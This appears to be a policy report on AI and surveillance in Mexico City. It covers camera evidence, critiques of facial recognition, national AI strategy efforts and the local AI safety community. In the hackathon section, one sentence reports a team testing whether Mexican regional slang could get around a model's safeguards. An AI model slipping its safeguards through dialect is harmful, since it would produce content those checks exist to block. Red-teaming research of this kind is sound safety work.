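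In a more useful comparison, Peña González reports that crime in the capital has fallen since 2019, the year the number of cameras roughly tripled, while it has risen in the wider metropolitan area. This is consistent with the city's case, but it cannot isolate the effect of the cameras, because the same administration also reformed the police, expanded criminal investigation and worked on the causes of violence. The capital also had about ten times as many police officers per resident as the State of Mexico in 2022 (8.64 per 1,000 against 0.88).

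The years before 2019 fit the city's case less well. The number of cameras almost doubled between 2012 and 2018, yet Peña González finds that progress on security stalled and in some respects reversed. The study does not credit the cameras alone, even though the city's science ministry sponsored it and the police and the C5 supplied information. Its praise for the C5 still deserves some caution because of those ties.

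Research from other countries suggests that cameras reduce crime modestly. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) pooled 40 years of evaluations, most of them from Britain and the United States. Crime fell by about 13 percent in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was clearest in car parks and larger where staff actively watched the screens, but there was no significant effect on violent crime. If these findings hold in Mexico City, the cameras probably reduce car theft more than assault, and adding cameras without adding operators will bring diminishing returns.

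The new posts would allow a much better test because the C5 installed them over several months. A researcher could compare streets that got a post early with similar streets that got one later. The study should include neighbouring streets, in case thieves moved there. It should also account for the help buttons, which may lead people to report crimes they would not otherwise have reported and so make streets with posts look more dangerous. Article 45 of the 2008 law already requires the police ministry to report every year on the results of its technology in high-crime areas, and such a study would be a good way to comply.

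### R3D's case against facial recognition

In May 2025 the digital rights group R3D published *No nos vean la cara*, on facial recognition in cities, airports and football stadiums. Pietrasanta, Macías and Narváez (2025) draw on more than four years of research and legal disputes over access to public records. Their two city cases are the video intelligence system in Coahuila, a northern state, and several municipal and state projects in Aguascalientes, in central Mexico. They criticise the lack of legislation, transparency and accountability around the technology in both states.

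This method is good at uncovering what authorities bought and which rules they followed. It cannot show how often the cameras misidentify people, and the report relies mostly on American tests for error rates. The findings from Coahuila and Aguascalientes also do not show that the C5 does the same. The complaint about legislation does apply to Mexico City, because the city's own law does not mention facial recognition. The complaint about transparency applies too, because Article 23 lets the police withhold so much information.

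The report explains facial recognition in terms that apply anywhere. The software finds a face in the image, adjusts its position and lighting, and turns it into a template, a set of measurements of the features. To verify someone, as at an airport gate, it compares the template with one stored face. To identify a stranger in the street, it searches a database. In both cases the result is a similarity score, and the operator sets the threshold, the minimum score that counts as a match. A lower threshold produces more false matches, while a higher one causes the software to miss more of the people the police are looking for.

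Pietrasanta and colleagues list several reasons why systems do worse in the street than in tests, including poor light, low resolution and the angle of the face. The angle could be a particular problem for the C5, since many of its cameras look down from posts nine or twenty metres high. Developers may also tune their products to the standard tests, which makes the published scores better than the results in use.

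The report's stronger evidence of bias comes from the US standards institute NIST, which tested 189 algorithms and found higher error rates for people with non-Caucasian features. In one comparison, false matches were 30 times as common between people of the same gender, country or age as between random pairs. This matters in Mexico City, where most passers-by share a nationality with most people on a police list. The report also cites an MIT study for error rates 12 to 19 percent higher on darker skin, but this evidence is weaker because the study tested software that guesses a person's gender, not software that matches faces.

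False matches have led to arrests of innocent people in Argentina, Brazil and the United States. One man in Argentina spent six days in custody. In Brazil, a system wrongly matched a woman to a criminal who was already in prison.

R3D would object even to a system that made no mistakes. A camera network that recognises faces can record where people go and whom they meet, and people who know this may stay away from protests. The argument is especially strong in the capital, where people from all over Mexico come to demonstrate. The report cites a 2022 Supreme Court ruling that mass collection of biometric data for use by the state seriously interferes with privacy. That case was about a national register of mobile phone users, so the ruling would support a legal challenge to street cameras but not decide it.

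The report also argues that nobody can give real consent to a camera that scans them from a distance. This is true, but it may not win a case in the capital, because the 2026 data law broadly exempts authorities from needing consent when they exercise their legal powers. Opponents would do better to argue that the police have no legal power to identify faces until a law clearly grants it.

Theft of facial templates is another concern, because people can't change their faces the way they change a stolen password. C5 (2025) responded to an FBI report about criminals who had exploited cameras by saying it knew of no successful intrusion into its core system. A database of faces would make the system a more attractive target.

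### A hypothetical day of face scans

Suppose the police connect facial recognition to some of the cameras and scan 1,000,000 faces in a day, including those of 100 people on a wanted list. The software detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. These numbers are invented.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not wanted | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

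The police receive about 1,090 alerts, of which 90 are correct. An officer who responds to an alert therefore has only about a one in twelve chance of finding a wanted person, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise a false match rate of one in a thousand. With 9,999 innocent people for every wanted one, even a tiny error rate produces more false alerts than correct ones.

A supporter could fairly answer that finding 90 wanted people in one day is an excellent result. If an operator needs two minutes to compare the photographs behind each alert, checking them all takes about 36 hours, which a small team could manage. But this works only if operators reject most of the alerts and officers do not stop anyone before the check. An operator who sees a wanted person's name beside a similar face may be inclined to accept the match.

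The example also makes assumptions that favor the technology. A million scans a day is only about eight faces per C5 camera, and a camera on a busy corner can capture that many in a minute. The 0.1 percent is the chance that an innocent person matches anyone on the list. If it were the chance of a false match in each comparison, a list of 100 people would produce roughly 95,000 false alerts a day. Before signing a contract, the city should ask the vendor which rate it is quoting, then measure that rate on its own cameras.

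## Think tanks, digital rights groups and the AI safety community

Groups outside government also try to influence AI policy from Mexico City. R3D opposes facial recognition, some groups write strategies with ministries and companies, and others train people to study the dangers of advanced AI. Much of this work concerns federal policy and has little to do with ADIP or the city congress.

### C Minds and the 2018 strategy

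Constanza Gómez Mont founded C Minds, a Mexican organisation that designs technology policy with governments and companies. In 2018 C Minds wrote *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico* with Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. According to *Mexico*, a history Gómez Mont co-wrote with Zapata, the UK's Prosperity Fund paid for the report, which summarised the views of more than 80 experts. The history's favourable view of the project therefore comes from a participant.

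The report made recommendations on government, research, skills, data infrastructure and ethics. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Mexico AI Strategy* lists the more concrete ones, including a steering group, an Office for AI to coordinate departments, a national research centre and AI training for civil servants.

Malta Business Weekly dates the report to June 2018, but the president's office launched a national AI strategy that March. In it, the office promised a public consultation on the report's longer-term recommendations, so officials must have seen at least a draft by then.

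The federal government acted on some of this advice by publishing general principles for AI and a tool for assessing the risks of autonomous systems in government. The strategy also planned a subcommission on AI under the president's office, with seats for industry, academia, civil society and some local governments. A new administration took office in December 2018, and much of the government's digital work stopped.

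Zapata and Gomez-Mont argue that this setback should not overshadow Mexico's progress in becoming the first Latin American country with an AI strategy. But the strategy lost its sponsor within nine months, so it could not have changed much. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, later said that efforts to write a new one had stalled. It noted that Mexico had fallen from 22nd to 68th in Oxford Insights' own index of governments' readiness for AI.

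### The IA2030Mx agenda

The coalition IA2030Mx was supposed to keep the work going whoever was in power. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the government launched it in 2018 with ten institutions and it grew to more than 110. The OECD's entry on the coalition's plan, *Mexican National AI Agenda*, gives the number of founders as nine and describes IA2030Mx as a citizen coalition. *Creating a national lead agency for artificial intelligence* (Flores, 2025) includes universities, companies, startups, public agencies and media organisations among its members.

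In late 2019 the coalition set up six working groups, with C Minds as chair, to draft recommendations for a national strategy. The groups covered ethics, public services, research, skills, data and cybersecurity, and Mexicans living abroad. The coalition also consulted experts and other interested parties. Claudia del Pozo, who then worked at C Minds, managed the agenda, according to Inter-American Dialogue's *Claudia del Pozo*. An OECD reference list dates the finished text to 2020.

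The agenda presents AI as a way to make companies more competitive and reduce inequality, while limiting social and environmental risks. The OECD entry also lists five objectives, such as finding out what industry needs from AI and keeping policy going when governments change. These objectives repeat the five actions of the government's March 2018 strategy almost word for word, so they are a poor guide to what the working groups recommended.

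No federal government has adopted the agenda as its official strategy. Ponce (2025), vice-president of the Mexican Society for Artificial Intelligence, noted in a June talk that Mexico still had no national strategy in force. A federal bill of October 2023 would have created an AI agency, with a 14-member board chaired by the president, to write a strategy. Flores's summary describes that agency as already founded, but the main text shows it was only a proposal.

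Some later federal measures resemble the agenda. The ethical principles of January 2026 address similar subjects to its chapters on ethics and public services. According to Secihti, the forum behind the principles had round tables on citizens and the state, social rights and national development. This is weak evidence of influence, since almost any AI strategy would include these subjects. The coalition has evaluated its own work but not published the results, so outsiders can't check which recommendations it thinks succeeded.

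### A trial of rules for explaining AI

From February to August 2021, C Minds also worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook, and the Inter-American Development Bank on a framework for making AI systems transparent and explainable. Ten Mexican companies that used AI tested the draft and a practical playbook and gave feedback before anyone proposed making the framework law. Del Pozo coordinated the trial, and INAI, the federal counterpart of INFO CDMX, supported the project.

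According to Meta's *AI Transparency & Explainability* (2023), the partners recommended that companies explain briefly and clearly how a system reaches decisions and handles data. They advised putting these explanations where people will see them, such as in a notification, instead of in a separate document. They also recommended checking that an explanation's benefits outweigh its cost.

If the city's welfare department followed the first two recommendations, the rejected applicant would at least learn why she ranked 10,400th. The cost test is more troublesome, because the department would pay for the explanation while the applicant would get most of the benefit. If the department applied the test itself, it could easily undervalue that benefit.

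A trial with ten willing companies can show whether a rule is workable, but not how an unwilling company would behave or whether customers would understand the explanations and use them to challenge mistakes. The federal Congress has since abolished INAI, the public body best placed to turn the results into guidance.

In the summer of 2023 del Pozo's team left C Minds and became the Eon Institute, an independent think tank. The Wilson Center's *Claudia del Pozo* describes the institute's director as still a senior consultant for C Minds and a member of a British government advisory council on emerging technologies in Mexico.

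The institute has since worked with the Wilson Center on AI in farming, health and finance. Their joint event in Mexico City included speakers from the berry company Driscoll's and a farm technology firm, according to the Wilson Center's *AI Governance in Latin America*. The Wilson Center reported that even hospitals keen on AI were reluctant to proceed without clear regulatory guidance. Rules can therefore encourage adoption as well as restrain it, an argument this group makes more often than the digital rights groups do.

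### The ANIA proposal

People often confuse the coalition's agenda with a later one from the Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA), the National AI Alliance. Alejandra Lagunes, then a federal senator, coordinated ANIA, which published its *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030* as advice to the incoming federal government. The OECD adds to the confusion by naming ANIA as the body responsible for carrying out the IA2030Mx agenda. Its separate entry for ANIA's own agenda records no evaluation.

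ANIA gathered its material through working groups and public forums. Vocero reported that an INAI official called for reform of the data-protection law at the presentation of their conclusions. Cisco, HP, Huawei and IBM took part in another ANIA forum, according to Tec de Monterrey, a private university. ANIA also helped UNESCO assess Mexico's readiness for AI, with more than 250 participants. The assessment, published by UN Mexico, recommended mapping the country's AI sector, sorting out the legal framework and designing institutions before issuing a strategy.

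The ANIA proposal asks the government to put AI in the National Development Plan, teach it at every level of education and create controlled test spaces for cybersecurity. It also calls for more research funding, centres of excellence and greater technological sovereignty. *Imaginarios de la inteligencia artificial en México* (Robles Belmont and Sued, 2026) compares the proposal with two OECD reports and criticises it for relying on public awareness more than regulation to limit harm, and on private investors for computing infrastructure. The proposal would monitor the environmental effects of data centres but not keep them out of areas where resources are scarce. The paper concludes that this approach makes it easier for foreign capital to enter Mexico than for the country to build its own scientific capacity.

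The point about regulation is sound, but the comparison overstates how much the agenda neglects infrastructure. One of the two OECD reports is entirely about national computing capacity, so any general agenda would cover that subject in less detail. The centres of excellence and research funding would also build local capacity if the government paid for them.

### Whether companies should help write the rules

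Critics can object that companies have too much influence over this kind of work. Meta helped run a trial of rules that could apply to its own products. ANIA's corporate participants sell the equipment and services that a national AI programme would buy. The British government also has commercial interests. It funded the 2018 report and ADIP's chatbot project with ODI, and in January 2026 its embassy held a meeting to connect British technology firms with Mexican businesses (Valverde, 2026, *United Kingdom, Mexico Set Path for AI and Data Sovereignty*).

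None of this proves that a sponsor changed a recommendation, since people who work on skills and innovation may prefer training to bans without encouragement from Huawei. Sponsors may have more influence at the start, when the partners choose what to study. In a trial of how to explain automated decisions, the participants assume that companies will keep making them and have no reason to ask whether a particular decision should be automated.

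Excluding companies would make the rules worse, because companies know what their systems record and which explanations they can produce, and a trial needs real products. Mexico's public bodies also have small budgets for such work, and Flores names the federal austerity policy as an obstacle to AI projects.

A reasonable compromise would let companies test a draft rule but not choose it. For the explainability trial, a regulator could have picked the rule, and the team could have recruited people an automated system had turned down for a loan or a job. Publishing each draft with the companies' comments would also have let outsiders see what changed and at whose request.

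### R3D, SocialTIC and Artículo 19

The digital rights groups more often first ask whether an authority should have a technology at all. If the police wanted to use facial recognition, a C Minds-style project might design a notice that explains each match to the person stopped. R3D would object to the scanning itself, as it did in its 2025 report on facial recognition. R3D also campaigned against the national register of mobile phone users that the Supreme Court struck down in 2022, although INAI and opposition senators brought the legal challenges.

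SocialTIC, a non-profit in Mexico City, trains journalists, activists and community groups in digital security and the use of data. Artículo 19 is the Mexico and Central America office of Article 19, a free-expression organisation founded in London. The three groups' best-known joint work, *Gobierno Espía* (2017), is about spyware, not AI. It documented attempts to infect the phones of Mexican journalists and activists with Pegasus, which its maker sells only to governments. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, provided technical help.

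Investigators in the Pegasus cases combined evidence from victims' phones with research into government purchases. The same methods would suit the dispute over the C5, but people scanned by a camera have no infected phone to examine, so purchase records and court cases become more important. Free-expression groups also have a direct interest in laws like San Luis Potosí's, which creates offences for AI imitations.

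These differences are not absolute. In August 2024 nine Mexican specialists proposed an AI policy based on human rights in *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024). Some of them had served on the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, as the Mexican government's nominees. Experts with official roles can evidently put rights first, and R3D would probably get further in the city congress with allies who know how officials work.

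### Effective altruism comes to the city

The AI safety community, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, arrived more recently than the think tanks and digital rights groups and has stronger ties abroad. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to do good, has supplied money and people for AI safety. Many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers of the century.

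Its first large project in Mexico City was a residency from November 2022 to January 2023. Participants from many countries received shared housing, offices and meals, at a total cost of about US$332,600. A grant programme of the FTX Future Fund provided the money, according to *Mexico EA Fellowship*. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, collapsed in the residency's first month, and the organisers cancelled their planned outreach in the city.

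In the comments on *Reflecting on the EA Mexico Residency Fellowship*, a former participant complained that most residents were not Mexican and that many had little contact with local members. The commenter calculated that the same money could have employed eight community organisers in Latin America for a year. An organiser replied that the residency was meant to connect the region with the international movement and that funding for both was available at the time, but did not show that the residency was the better use of the money.

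The first EAGx conference in Latin America took place during the residency. Local EA members organise EAGx conferences with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism. EA Global's *EAGxLatinAmerica 2023* gives the venue as the Museo Casa de la Bola. Topics included AI, forecasting, animal welfare, global catastrophic risks and community building, but it is unclear how many of the 61 sessions dealt with AI. *What Has EAGxLatAm 2023 Taught Us* (Ikta, AmAristizabal and colleagues, 2023) reports that 223 people came, well below the 350 the organisers had planned for, partly because the collapse of FTX limited travel grants.

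The conference has returned every year since, at Universum, the science museum of the national university, UNAM.

| Conference | Dates | Attendance | Cost per person, without organisers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGxLatAm 2023 | 6–8 January 2023 | 223 | $1,089 |
| EAGxLATAM 2024 | 16–18 February 2024 | 253 | $501 |
| EAGxCDMX 2025 | 14–16 March 2025 | 182 | about $465 |
| EAGxCDMX 2026 | 20–22 March 2026 | unknown | unknown |

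The change of name in 2025 came with a more local focus. Two-thirds of the talks that year were in Spanish, up from almost half in 2024, according to *EAGxCDMX 2025 Retrospective* (Ikta, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025). The talks it highlights were on careers, rationality, community building and mental health, so this was not really an AI policy conference. EA Global's *EAGxCDMX 2026* lists the safe development of AI as one of five main areas, along with poverty, animal welfare, climate change and pandemics.

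The organisers judge success mainly by "connections", meaning new people attendees would feel able to contact. By the method used in 2024, each connection would have cost about $99 in 2025, up from the $83 reported in *EAGxLATAM 2024 Retrospective*. The organisers report about $70 for 2025 because they stopped halving the number of connections, which had avoided counting each pair twice, although they also began to include their own pay in the cost. The 2025 figure comes from a survey that only a third of attendees answered, and it cannot show whether anyone went on to work on AI safety or public policy.

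### AI safety courses and research

In January and February 2024 the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a private university, hosted an eight-week fellowship on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Fellows had a mentor and worked from an office in the Condesa neighbourhood. According to *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship*, they could study topics such as how to interpret the inner workings of models or how governments might control access to computing power.

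The office caused an argument with local EA members. Malagon, a lead organiser of the 2023 conference, questioned its cost and the impression it made, and complained that it had earlier turned away local members for lack of room. In *Coworking space in Mexico City*, the programme's staff replied that it was a university project and was never meant to build an EA community. Their reply was reasonable, but visitors who stay for two months are unlikely to learn much about city politics unless someone local introduces them.

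The most active group in 2026 is AI Safety México, a volunteer network. Its biggest recent event was a research hackathon held outside the capital, in Mérida and Guadalajara, from 19 to 21 June, with a few people joining online. The group reports 65 attendees, most of them students or people early in their careers, and 19 projects. None of the participants had previously published research on AI safety. The event cost about US$35 per person because universities and the Jalisco state government provided free venues.

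The organisers found that many participants wanted to build a product, and mentors had to steer them towards research questions. One team tested whether Mexican regional slang could get around a model's safeguards, and another wrote a playbook for auditing AI systems in use. A project on AI regulation and sovereignty won a place in a longer fellowship with Apart Research, the international organisation behind the event.

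Some of the group's other work reaches people in Mexico City online. Ángel Tenorio, one of its organisers, helped lead an introductory course in Spanish in February and March 2026 (*ENAIS AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter Spanish Edition*). Members also met to discuss that year's International AI Safety Report (*About SALA AI*). *AI Safety Mexico*, an earlier pilot survey in Yucatán, found broad support for government regulation and a specialised AI safety agency. It grew out of an AI safety course and covered only one state, so it is a poor guide to opinion in the capital.

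Vigía, which two researchers developed with the group, is the project closest to everyday government. It scans the federal government's official gazette every day for rules that involve AI, including those that never use the term. Vigía's *Government AI Impact Assessment* sorts the risks into 15 categories, from discrimination to loss of control over autonomous systems. Extending the method to the city's gazette would be useful, because the city's data-protection law covers AI without naming it.

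None of these organisers reports working with ADIP, the C5 or the city congress. Their clearest government contact is in Jalisco, where a state official judged hackathon projects and the state government has stayed in touch. In the capital, they know researchers at UNAM's institute for applied mathematics and systems, which also supplied judges. A modest first project with the city would be to test how well Xoli, the tourism chatbot, handles local slang.
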